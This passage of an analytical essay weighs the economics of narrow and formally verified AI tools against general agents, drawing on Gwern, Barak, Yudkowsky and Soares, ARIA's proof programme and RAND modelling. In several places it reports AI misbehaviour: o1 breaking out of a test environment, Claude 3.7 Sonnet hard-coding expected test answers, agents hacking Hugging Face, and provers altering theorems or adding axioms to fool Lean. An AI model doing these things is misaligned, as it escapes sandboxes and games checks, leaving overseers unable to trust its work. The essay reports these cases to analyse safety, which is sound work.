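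| Foresight Institute | Replace agents in many uses, given the right incentives | Limited agency and human oversight |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Controlled systems, including agents, beat uncontrolled ones | Ordinary engineering controls and supervision |

Most of these arguments apply equally to tools that nobody has verified. A laboratory that accepts Aguirre's case can buy a tested protein model and let its scientists check the results. Proof becomes important when a tool must act faster than people can check it, as a grid controller does.

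### From benefits to demand

Even if tools could deliver almost all of AI's benefits, people might still want agents, because the benefits Aguirre and Tegmark list are not the ones that buyers of agents mainly pay for. Their list includes cures, scientific discoveries and better education, which are good for society as a whole. But Aguirre himself writes that companies see AGI as a way to automate human labour and capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output. A tool that keeps people closely involved cannot offer companies that, because they hope to avoid the cost of employing those people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that human oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to operate autonomously.

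The interests of workers and employers diverge here. Aguirre cites modelling by Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI automates more parts of each job, then collapse once it can replace workers entirely. He takes this as a reason to stop at tools, since society would get the productivity gains and keep the wages. But employers pay those wages, so they have an incentive to go further and replace workers.

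Even when a tool and an agent do the same job, a small difference in benefit can decide which one a company buys. Suppose a company would gain £95,000 a year from a set of tools and £100,000 from an agent at the same price. The company buys the agent, even though the tools supply 95 per cent of the benefit. Suppose the agent also causes £8,000 of expected harm a year, of which £2,000 falls on the company and the rest on other people. The agent is then worth £98,000 to the company but only £92,000 to society, so the company still buys it. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, it would choose the tools. Aguirre could therefore be right that tools are best for society but wrong if he expected companies to buy them without such a law, which explains his interest in liability.

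Aguirre is baffled that venture capitalists would want AGI, which he expects to put the start-ups they fund out of business. He also thinks many companies have not noticed that AGI would eventually displace them. Convincing them might change what they say about AGI but not what they buy, because a company that refuses to use agents does almost nothing to prevent AGI and may lose customers to competitors that use them.

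Tegmark makes a stronger claim about states. In a November 2024 post included in the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, he called AGI "so uncontrollable that China won't want it either". The same newsletter reported that a US congressional commission had just recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, so at least some official advisers still wanted it. A government that came to share Tegmark's fears might stop wanting AGI, but its reason would be the danger, and it would have that reason even if no narrow tools existed.

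Aguirre and Tegmark can concede most of this, because they want governments to restrict AGI whatever customers prefer, and they need tools only to make the restriction bearable. Aguirre adds that building AGI too late is a smaller mistake than building it too soon, which may mean losing control permanently. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools cannot, he argues, humanity can build it once someone can guarantee its safety, and almost everyone will still benefit. This is a good argument for a collective decision to wait, although much of the harm from waiting would fall on people who die before the delayed cures arrive. It gives a single company little reason to wait while its competitors continue.

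A better argument that tools can displace agents without a law starts from what customers want from an agent, which is a result reached in a way they would have approved. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, described a person who gives an AI system access to email and a bank account, tells it to make money and goes to sleep. By morning it may have taken 20,000 actions. Aguirre replied that autonomy and control are almost opposites, since control requires the human input that autonomy removes. The owner can spend hours checking the actions or accept whatever the system did. If an agent saves a hundred hours of work but needs seventy hours of checking, it saves only thirty hours overall, so a buyer can see without a law that a tool that saves forty is the better choice.

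This reply holds for work in which mistakes are hard to spot and expensive for the buyer, such as hospital care. It is much weaker for work the buyer can check easily, such as software with a thorough set of tests, and it does not apply when mistakes harm strangers rather than the buyer. It also becomes weaker as agents become more reliable, because their work needs less checking.

Verified tools are better able than the human-guided tools that Aguirre mostly describes to compete for customers who want to save labour. Once a checker has accepted the proof that a tool meets a requirement, nobody needs to approve each command to enforce that requirement, so a grid operator can run the tool unattended without giving up control. This works only for tasks that engineers can specify, though, and employees or an agent must still choose the tasks and connect them.

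## The argument that agents outcompete tools

The pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that tools will lose to agents wherever the two compete. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, dated 2016 in Gwern's *'AI economics' directory*, answers Karnofsky's proposal with two separate arguments. The first is that agents are worth more economically because they deliver results instead of advice. The second is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from.

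Gwern uses "Tool AI" in Karnofsky's sense, for systems that only advise. Any system that acts by itself is an "Agent AI", however narrow its job, so a grid controller with a safety proof would count as an agent. Gwern's argument that agents outcompete advisory tools may therefore not apply to verified tools.

### The human bottleneck

A trader would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. Requiring a person to approve each action also slows the whole process.

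Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows by how much. Suppose approval takes up a fraction h of the time a job needs today, and the AI system's part of the work becomes s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

Even with an infinitely fast AI system, this factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ h. If approval takes half of the job's current time, the job can run at most twice as fast as it does now, or at most ten times as fast if approval takes a tenth of the time.

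Faster AI also makes the approver more expensive to keep. In a hypothetical job, the AI system works for 90 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result:

| Speed of the AI system | Total time with approval | Total time without approval | Speed-up from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.1 times |
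| 100 times faster | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 12 times |

A company may keep a human approver today, when removing the check would save little, but reconsider once the AI system is a hundred times faster. Gwern adds that the company may then accept a system that is worse than the human in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

The human contribution can also shrink until it does harm. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

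Companies can ease the bottleneck by hiring more approvers, which lets them handle more jobs at once but doesn't make any single job faster. But hiring can be difficult. The US Air Force, for example, struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Amdahl's law limits what agents can gain by skipping approvals. If a drug trial takes five years and human approvals add a week, removing the approvals shortens the project by less than half a per cent.

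The bottleneck argument is strong against advisory systems, which need human approval before anything is done. These include Karnofsky's general tool and Bengio's Scientist AI when it advises people. The argument has little force against a verified controller, which can act without that approval. Gwern's own examples of a trading algorithm and a chess program support this, since both are narrow. They show that buyers want autonomy, which a narrow AI tool can also offer.

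Proof could be useful even in trading. In 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital made trades that lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Gwern does not find this surprising, because a high-speed trading firm cannot stay profitable if many people have to check its decisions. A program with a proved limit on the size of its orders could reduce such losses without waiting for a person to step in. But people would still have to revise the specification when the business changed. If that happened every week and each revision took a month, people would again be the bottleneck.

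### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument would matter even if customers wanted only advice. A system that can act may look for the examples it would learn most from, while one that learns from a fixed dataset is limited to the examples in it.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a component fails, to the nearest degree, and the answer is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing at random temperatures would probably take thousands of tests. If the engineer instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range. Choosing examples instead of drawing them at random can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1 ÷ ε to roughly the logarithm of 1 ÷ ε. This is a best case, with one unknown number and tests that are always accurate.

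Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. A neural network can choose which part of an image to study and how long to work on a problem. A training program can choose the next batch of data or the design of the network itself. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. YouTube made a similar change to its recommender, which had only predicted the next video a user would watch. It trained the recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. One of the developers called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

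A system trained only on experts' records also gets few examples of how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. For example, a controller trained on the records of a well-run grid might fail in an emergency that the grid's operators had always prevented.

These are good reasons to let a system act while it learns, but much weaker reasons to let it act without limits once it is in use. Choosing which pictures to study is also very different from having access to a bank account. Engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulated grid, where blackouts do no harm, and then prove properties of the finished controller. The ARIA programme had planned to do this. AlphaGo and YouTube's recommender are also narrow, as are most of the uses of reinforcement learning that Gwern lists from a talk by Google's Jeff Dean, such as cooling data centres and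 laying out chips.

The agent's one remaining advantage is that it can keep learning on the job. If a verified controller changes its own behaviour, the old proof may no longer apply, so each update needs a new check. Rechecking takes little work when the job stays the same for years, but a great deal when it changes every week.

### Why an agent can always act as a tool

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to give advice and do nothing else. If T is the set of things the tool can do and A is the larger set open to the agent, then

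best result available in A ≥ best result available in T.

The agent does better than the tool where action helps, and equally well where action is useless, because there it behaves like the tool. Gwern says this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out.

The inequality concerns the best behaviour available, which may not be the behaviour that training produces. It also leaves out what a buyer pays to find out which of the two it has got. A buyer compares

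benefit − cost of assurance − expected loss from mistakes,

and a larger set of possible actions can increase both of the costs. Suppose an agent would save a grid operator £10.2 million a year and a verified controller would save £10 million. If the agent's extra freedom adds a 1 per cent annual chance of a blackout costing £50 million, the expected loss is £500,000, which more than cancels its advantage. The agent becomes the better purchase only if that chance is below 0.4 per cent.

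The operator would need about 750 years without such a blackout to show this with 95 per cent confidence from observation alone. Simulations and shorter tests would help only if they resembled the real grid. A proof can replace much of this evidence, but its world model must also resemble the real grid.

Extra freedom is dangerous because an agent that usually behaves like a tool can still do something else. The introduction to the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The operator could block every action outside dispatch, but that would turn the agent into a narrow AI tool.

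Gwern accepts part of this. He writes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. He expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse". An agent that poses an unacceptable risk is considerably worse, so a grid operator cannot decide what to buy from the superset argument alone.

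### Work that nobody foresaw

The strongest argument for agents is about generality, which Gwern covers mainly in a note. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on whether enough ordinary software could make AGI unnecessary. Bostrom thought programmers couldn't feasibly write a special program for every task in a modern economy. Even if they could, some tasks would change and new ones would appear before they finished. He thought software that could learn new tasks, and discover which tasks needed doing, would have a great advantage. He considered software development especially important because a system that can do it can also improve itself.

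When a storm brings down a line, the grid operator's verified controller reroutes power and keeps every other line within its limits. Somebody must also find a repair crew, negotiate with the owner of a blocked road, warn a hospital whose generator is under repair, and explain the failure to the regulator. Each decision affects the others, and the next storm will bring a different combination of jobs. Engineers could build a tool for any one of these jobs, but they could not have listed them all in advance.

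Agents also have an advantage on small jobs. Suppose a company has 2,000 kinds of office task, each worth £5,000 a year. A verified tool for one task, at £100,000, would take 20 years to pay for itself, so nobody would build it. An agent that could do half of the tasks would do £5 million worth of work a year, so it would be a bargain at £1 million. The agent's developer can also spread its costs over every customer and every task.

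Even a familiar task can change in ways that break a fixed script. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* gives the example of a program that follows such a script to book a flight. The program may work under normal conditions, but it gets stuck or buys the wrong ticket if the airline changes its booking procedure. An agent can look for another way to book the flight. A proof that the script never spends more than £500 would limit the customer's spending, but it wouldn't ensure that the script books the right flight.

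Advocates of tools can reply that AI will make narrow products cheap enough to build on demand, as Drexler expected. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also argue for specialised AI over human-like generality. But their goal is intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Each skill would be specialised, but the system that learns them would have to be very adaptable. As with Drexler's services, customers would still need generality, but in the system that supplies the tools rather than in the tools themselves.

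Safety proofs do not answer this argument, because a proof needs a specification and nobody can specify a task that nobody has thought of. The operator can still use the controller for dispatch but has a reason to buy an agent as well. The money at stake depends on how much of the economy consists of unforeseen tasks, which a growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, helps to estimate.

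The argument is weaker against the claim that verified tools make waiting tolerable. During an agreed wait, employees would keep handling storms and small office jobs. Society would give up the savings from automating that work, but no operator would lose business to a rival that had automated it.

### The forklift and its driver

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rejects the idea that agents and tools are mainly competitors. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compared intelligence to physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, although the forklift has no goals of its own. In the same way, a person or an AI agent could use the intelligence of a language model trained to predict text.

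When readers asked him about Gwern's essay, Barak replied that the question was more about specialisation than competition. Prediction from a fixed body of text turns computation into intelligence very efficiently, because a system that learns by acting has to wait for the results of its actions. Developers could therefore put nearly all of their computation into a predictor and add a light "adapter" to make it a chatbot or an agent. For models of the GPT-3.5 generation, he put the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9 per cent.

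Later research supports his point about efficiency. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much information a model gets from the two methods. A model trained by prediction gets some information from every word or part of a word, while a model trained by reinforcement learning may write thousands of words and then learn only whether its final answer was right.

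His figure of 99.9 per cent no longer holds, however. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and all of its gains over 18 months came from later training. Digital Applied reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, used more computation for the later training of its Composer 1.5 model than for the base model.

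The predictor still matters a great deal. Sasha Rush of Cursor wrote in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better prediction in the base model led to better results from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning by training small language models on human chess games, then rewarding them for solving chess puzzles. In one small model, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew, but the quality of the original predictor still largely determined how well the model played afterwards. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly improved their chance of solving it within sixteen attempts. On hard puzzles,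 it sometimes led models to play correct moves that they had almost never tried before.

Barak's reply therefore weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence, since much of an agent's ability can come from a part that does not act. But it does little to support the case for verified tools, because the forklift in his analogy represents a general model, and that model's usefulness to agents is a reason to build agents. Barak also wrote that he was not claiming tools alone could provide the same economic benefits.

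### Whether useful training produces agency

The forklift comparison also assumes that a system can become very capable without acquiring goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute this in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that training an AI system on harder problems will make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend that. Soares had already made this argument in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*.

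*Resources for Chapter 3*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses "wanting" to describe the behaviour of a system that reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when it meets obstacles, whatever it may feel. This partly answers the objection in Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on theoretical computer science, that treating computer systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

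The supplement proposes a mechanism in *The Road to Wanting*, which compares two drivers. One memorises the turns from one place to another, while the other learns the street map and works out routes. Only the second can cope with a closed road or a new destination. Training that rewards success on many different problems should therefore favour systems that predict the consequences of their actions and search for ones that lead to success. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such planning is useful even in small amounts, so it can develop gradually.

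*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* applies this argument to medicine. A cure for ageing would seem to require a system that decides what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and persists when they fail. Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure that a cure for cancer would require such a system, and accept that a simple drug discovery might be enough for Alzheimer's disease.

The main example in *Aren't AIs just tools?* is OpenAI's o1, which met a broken test during a computer security exercise and broke out of its test environment to fix it. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The paper also cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Both cases show that training for success can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they are weaker evidence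 that no system could do the same work without such behaviour.

The argument is most troubling for broad tools, such as an AI scientist that is supposed to cure diseases without pursuing goals. With AlphaFold, biologists chose the problem and decided what to do with the answers. If the hardest discoveries require an AI system to make those choices too, society would lose more by waiting than Aguirre expects.

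A dispatch controller also steers towards an outcome and corrects for disturbances, but its only actions are commands to power stations, and its proof limits the effects of those commands whatever training has produced inside it. *Tools want to become agents* makes an older argument, that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend turning itself into an agent. This argument fails for the controller because it can only set the output of power stations, so it cannot make such a recommendation.

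### Agents since 2025

Developers soon acted as Gwern had predicted. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman expected the first agents to "join the workforce", and Microsoft and Google presented agents at their developer conferences. Buyers took longer to convince. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 but two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". In early 2026 Interconnects' *Get Good at Agents* described its author's plan to change how he worked so that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could help.

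Skilled users dismissed agents while they were unreliable and adopted them once they improved. This fits Gwern's claim that people would choose agents unless they were considerably worse. It also fits Barak's view, because the agents still relied on other software. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

Programming is a favourable case for agents, since tests can catch many of their mistakes and a bad change is usually easy to undo. Coding agents mostly replaced programmers' own work and assistants that suggested code, neither of which came with a safety proof. Their success is therefore strong evidence that agents outcompete tools that only advise, but weak evidence about whether a grid operator would give up a verified controller. Usage data are a better measure than such testimony of how far agents have spread beyond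 programming.

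## The argument that verified tools feed demand for general AI

Verified tools could sell well and still increase demand for general AI. Engineers use general models to make the tools, agents can do more with good tools, and developers can use proof checkers to train better models. If these effects outweigh the sales that agents lose to finished tools, a programme that funds verified tools to slow the race to general AI speeds it up instead.

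### General models as an ingredient

The gatekeeper workflow uses general AI at every stage, from drafting the world model to finding the proof. The controller in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also begins as a frontier model. Engineers would train it further for its one job, and perhaps prune and compress it, until a proof about its behaviour became feasible. Dalrymple told TNW (2024), a technology news site, that relying too heavily on formal logic could mean building AI capabilities from scratch. He preferred to use frontier capabilities "as an engine to drive at speed", with mathematics as the rails.

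The programme's 2026 plan relies on agents as well as models. Ammann wants ARIA's toolkit to let "fleets of AI agents" produce software and designs with proofs attached. She expects agents to use the underlying database more heavily than people do, with many exploring different proofs in parallel. Anyone who works this way has to buy or run general agents.

For a while, specialised provers seemed to offer an alternative to general AI. In March 2026 the AI team of Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports that the model proved 28.9 per cent of the problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition, with up to 32 attempts at each. Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro proved 1.2 per cent. But by September, according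 to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems had solved all 672 problems, including one that used DeepSeek V4, a general model.

The specialised provers were themselves built using general models. Meituan started from the base model of its own general system. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used the general model DeepSeek-V3 to break theorems into smaller steps for a small prover to fill in, then trained a larger prover on the results. A buyer of proofs therefore depends on general AI whether the prover is specialised or general. But the money need not go to a frontier developer, because Meituan and DeepSeek give these provers away and users pay only for computing power.

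A verified tool's effect on demand for general AI depends more on what the tool replaces than on how much general AI it uses. Suppose that making a dispatch controller requires £400,000 of general AI, and that the controller then runs for ten years without any. If the grid operator would otherwise have spent £300,000 a year on a general agent, the controller cuts its spending on general AI from £3 million to £400,000. If the operator would otherwise have kept its old software, that spending rises from nothing to £400,000. Frequent changes to the grid would increase spending on the controller in both cases, because each change requires new proof work.

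During an agreed wait, operators could not buy unrestricted agents, so only the second case could arise. Verified tools would then bring frontier developers some income they would otherwise lack. This income would make the wait easier for them to accept, but it would also help them keep the staff and computers they would need to break the agreement.

Narrow tools can add to demand for general AI whether or not they are verified. A company that asks a coding agent for an unverified dispatch program still buys general AI. But some narrow tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, were built without a general model.

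### Cheap checking and new work for agents

Ammann argues that AI can now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. She expects this to lead to security failures that nobody prevents and to keep people from adopting useful applications because they don't trust them. Similarly, Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that developers increasingly accept an agent's code with little or no review, which removes the traditional safeguard against code that looks right but does the wrong thing.

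The cost of checking can decide whether a customer hires an agent. Suppose an agent charges £200,000 to write control software worth £3 million to a grid operator. If checking the software thoroughly enough to use it costs £5 million, the operator would lose £2.2 million, so it doesn't hire the agent. If better proof tools cut the cost of checking to £500,000, the operator would gain £2.3 million, so it hires the agent.

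The same reasoning applies to a market of ten operators, for whom such software would be worth £1 million, £2 million and so on up to £10 million. Five of them hire the agent when checking costs £5 million, and all ten do when it costs £0.5 million. A 90 per cent fall in the price of checking therefore doubles purchases of agent work. The cross-price elasticity is about −1.1, so checking and agents are complements.

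Proof technology can lower demand for agents when customers buy it inside a finished product. Suppose a vendor uses an agent to write one dispatch controller, proves it safe and sells it to all ten operators for £300,000 each. Commissioning and checking their own software would cost each operator £700,000, so they buy the controller, and only the vendor commissions an agent. By contrast, proof technology raises demand for agents when customers buy it as a checking service. Finished products work best for needs that many customers share. If every factory needs different software, cheap checking is more likely to lead factory owners to use agents.

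ARIA's programme gave up training a verified controller and put the money into proof tools, which moved it from developing a substitute for general AI towards developing a complement to it. Ammann hopes these tools will let AI operate in areas that now require human oversight "at every step". That may make AI safer in those areas, but it also opens those areas to general agents.

People can sometimes check AI output with little effort even without a proof. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that uses a model to generate several versions of a program, finds inputs for which their results differ, and has the developer choose the right result. In a small study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. Proofs matter most for jobs such as running a power grid, where a single untested case could cause a blackout.

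Even with perfect proof search, checking would still cost money, because only the user can say whether a specification matches what they wanted. If human review of the specification accounts for £400,000 of the £500,000 in the example, better AI provers can save at most another £100,000.

### Agents that call specialist tools

Agents can also become more valuable by using finished tools. For instance, a grid operator's planning agent might run a verified dispatch program thousands of times to see how the network would perform with a new power line. A better dispatch program would make the agent's plans more useful.

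Some measured examples come from mathematics, where the specialist tool is Lean. When Meituan's prover could send drafts to Lean and correct them, its score rose from 4.9 to 10.4 per cent on PutnamBench and from 19.9 to 36.1 per cent on ProofNet, a set of university-level theorems. Meituan counted every call to Lean against the same limit of 32, so these gains did not come from extra attempts.

Developers also train general models to use tools. For *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), Meituan's team had a model attempt each task several times with tools and several times without. They kept the tasks it usually completed with tools and usually failed without them, so the model practised on work it needed tools for. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training environment in which a general model searches American company filings, extracts evidence and submits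 an answer with its sources.

But tools can also reduce how much general AI each task requires. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, tool use cut LongCat-Flash-Thinking's average output from 19,653 to 6,965 tokens (words or parts of words) without making it less accurate. Users would have to give it 2.8 times as many problems to bring its total output back to the old level. Cheaper answers might attract that many, but the test did not measure whether they would.

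These results show technical complementarity, meaning that a model and a tool together achieve more than the model alone. Economic complementarity also requires customers to buy more agent work when the tool becomes better or cheaper. Lean is free, so price changes can't be used to test this. The results may also apply less well to laboratory work, where an agent that uses AlphaFold still has to wait for experiments.

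Agents can also use unverified tools, such as a good weather model that nobody has proved anything about. A proof lets people trust a tool even when the agent might misuse it. If a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens, a laboratory has less reason to stop an agent from operating it unattended.

### Proof checkers as a training signal

Reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the score a model receives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with a simple task. A model must convert six symbols into six pairs of digits, where each digit is 1 or 2, but the scoring program checks only the last pair. A random guess has a one in four chance of getting that pair right and a one in 4,096 chance of getting all six right. An answer with only the last pair right earns the same reward as a fully correct one, so the model can improve its score without learning the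 task.

Scoring only the final answer causes similar problems in longer reasoning. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) translated models' reasoning into formal logic and checked each step. Even when the final answer was right, the checks disproved 39.3 per cent of the steps.

A proof checker examines the whole argument. Ren and colleagues had their model write 32 proofs of each theorem and scored each one 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. Training compares each score with the average for that theorem and makes the model more likely to write proofs like the ones that scored above it. If Lean accepts eight proofs, the average is 0.25, so an accepted proof is 0.75 above it and a rejected one 0.25 below. If Lean accepts all 32 or none, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Developers therefore need a steady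 supply of problems that are difficult but not impossible for their latest model.

In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said frontier companies were "eager for new, challenging tasks" and that examples such as verifying a firewall could be invaluable to them. ARIA would release its toolkit as open source so that the companies could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. He said a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. He called the arrangement "a win-win", since models that are better at proofs would also make ARIA's tools more useful. On his account, the tools and the models are complements, since improving one makes the other more useful.

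Other researchers have extended the method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to score individual steps as well as whole proofs, so a model can learn from the correct steps in a failed proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes similar rewards for proofs about software. These proofs are closer to what a verified tool needs.

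Models can still cheat a proof checker. Meituan's team found proofs that changed the theorem or added invented axioms to get past Lean, so they wrote a second program to compare each proof with the original statement. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also argues for auditing proofs in Lean's kernel, the small trusted core of the checker.

A poor specification is harder to catch. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but it didn't require the result to contain all the common elements, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model trained on that specification could get the highest score for useless programs. Similarly, a controller could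 meet a rule against overloaded power lines by cutting off every customer.

### Whether skill at proofs carries over

Training against proof checkers would do little for general agents if it only made them better at proofs, and the evidence so far on whether it does more is mixed. Cao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to combine ordinary reasoning with formal checks. It averaged 51.9 per cent on six tests of logic, mathematics and science, compared with 37.0 per cent for a version trained on the same data without the checks. But the model could also run checks during the tests, so some of the gain may have come from the tool rather than from better reasoning.

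Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, rewarded models for individual steps in solving logic puzzles written in everyday language. For each step, a solver tested whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If not, the step was valid and earned a higher reward. This improved the accuracy of four models on three sets of puzzles, though all four models were small and the puzzles came with formal-logic versions of their premises.

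Other results suggest that the skill is narrower. After extensive training on proofs, Meituan's prover did only about as well on ordinary reasoning as the company's general model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models could plan a proof but often failed to write it correctly in an unfamiliar formal language. If skill doesn't always carry over from one formal language to another, it may help little with tasks such as negotiating with a supplier.

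Still, developers see enough benefit to include proofs in general training. Meituan added Lean-checked proofs to the training data for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, and later used data from its prover to improve the formal reasoning of that model's successor. The proof tool therefore contributed directly to a general model, although better all-round performance was not the documented aim.

Proof checkers are one of many sources of reliable scores, though their scores are harder to cheat than the others. NVIDIA's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists training environments for mathematics, science, programming, search and tool use. A simulator built for a grid controller could become another, even if nobody completed the safety proof.

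During an agreed wait, better training could matter more than extra sales because it would give each participant a more capable agent to release if they broke the agreement.

### Profits from narrow AI

Profits from narrow products might also pay for the computing power and staff behind general models, but the evidence is thin. Meituan makes its money mainly from delivery and other local services, and NVIDIA from chips, so companies can fund general models from other businesses. But neither company attributes that funding to narrow AI in its papers, and profits from any other product would serve equally well. A firm that sells only grid controllers has no general model to spend its profits on. This kind of funding also doesn't depend on whether the narrow products are proven safe.

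### Defence, timing and control over release

Supporters of verified tools can accept that the tools help general AI and still think they are worth building. One reason is that proofs may help defenders more than attackers. An attacker can simply test a suspected flaw, whereas a defender needs assurance that no such flaw exists, which only a proof can give. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter.

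Proofs could also help people supervise AI. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained models on those labels to find mistakes. On four of five tests, these models did better than models trained on human labels. The paper suggests using them to give feedback on proofs that are too hard for people to check, which would help with oversight, but also as a reward for training stronger provers.

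Ammann hopes that better oversight will let a small team direct a much larger fleet of agents. If it does, companies would have reason to buy more agents. The benefits for defence and oversight are therefore a good argument that the additional AI might be safer, but they don't show that there would be less AI.

Another reply is that frontier developers will acquire these skills anyway, as Dalrymple expected when he cancelled the machine-learning work. The record largely supports him, since DeepSeek was training models against Lean seven months before he made his offer. On this view, ARIA's toolkit changes only how quickly developers improve and what they practise on. That effect is probably small for mathematics, where Lean and many problems are already public. It could be larger for power grids and other physical systems, for which developers have fewer formal models to train on. Dalrymple's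 expectation is in tension with his offer, because a toolkit that was invaluable to frontier developers would have to give them something they could not easily get elsewhere.

A programme could limit the spillover by controlling what it releases. To do this, Dalrymple's thesis proposed keeping the proof language and checker open but doing the machine-learning work in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements. A board would decide whether the benefits of any release exceeded the risks. Dalrymple thought that success would make AI substantially easier to misuse, and that the results therefore must not spread irreversibly.

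That division largely disappeared with the machine-learning work, because the remaining tooling is open source or permissively licensed by default. But ARIA could still publish the checker while withholding the collections of hard problems that are most useful for training. Companies can also keep their finished applications private. Both theses mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a vendor convince a customer that a controller has a valid safety proof without revealing the proof. In 2024 Dalrymple described the computation these proofs require as substantial but falling.

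## How much of general AI's value narrow tools can supply

Aguirre hopes that tools can supply nearly all of AI's benefits, and Dalrymple gives a 5 per cent threshold, but neither drew on an estimate of what tools could produce. Economists can try to make such an estimate by modelling a whole economy with and without general agents, or by adding up what tools might save in particular industries.

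Sytsma (2025) modelled the whole economy for RAND in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. On average, the modelled economy in 2045 was 3.68 times as large with general agents as with no AI, but only 1.03 times as large with tools alone.

### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma describes two extreme scenarios to mark the limits of what might happen, and he expects a mixture in practice. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that assist people under human supervision. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, work unsupervised and copy themselves.

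Both worlds start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology. Output in each year is

capital⁰·³⁵ × (technology × labour)⁰·⁶⁵.

In Tool World, labour means human workers. In Agent World it also includes agents, each doing the work of one to ten people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how much each agent needs. Between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP goes into this hardware, and its price falls by 15 per cent a year. At some point between 2026 and 2030, agents become able to replicate themselves, so their number can grow faster than the stock of hardware.

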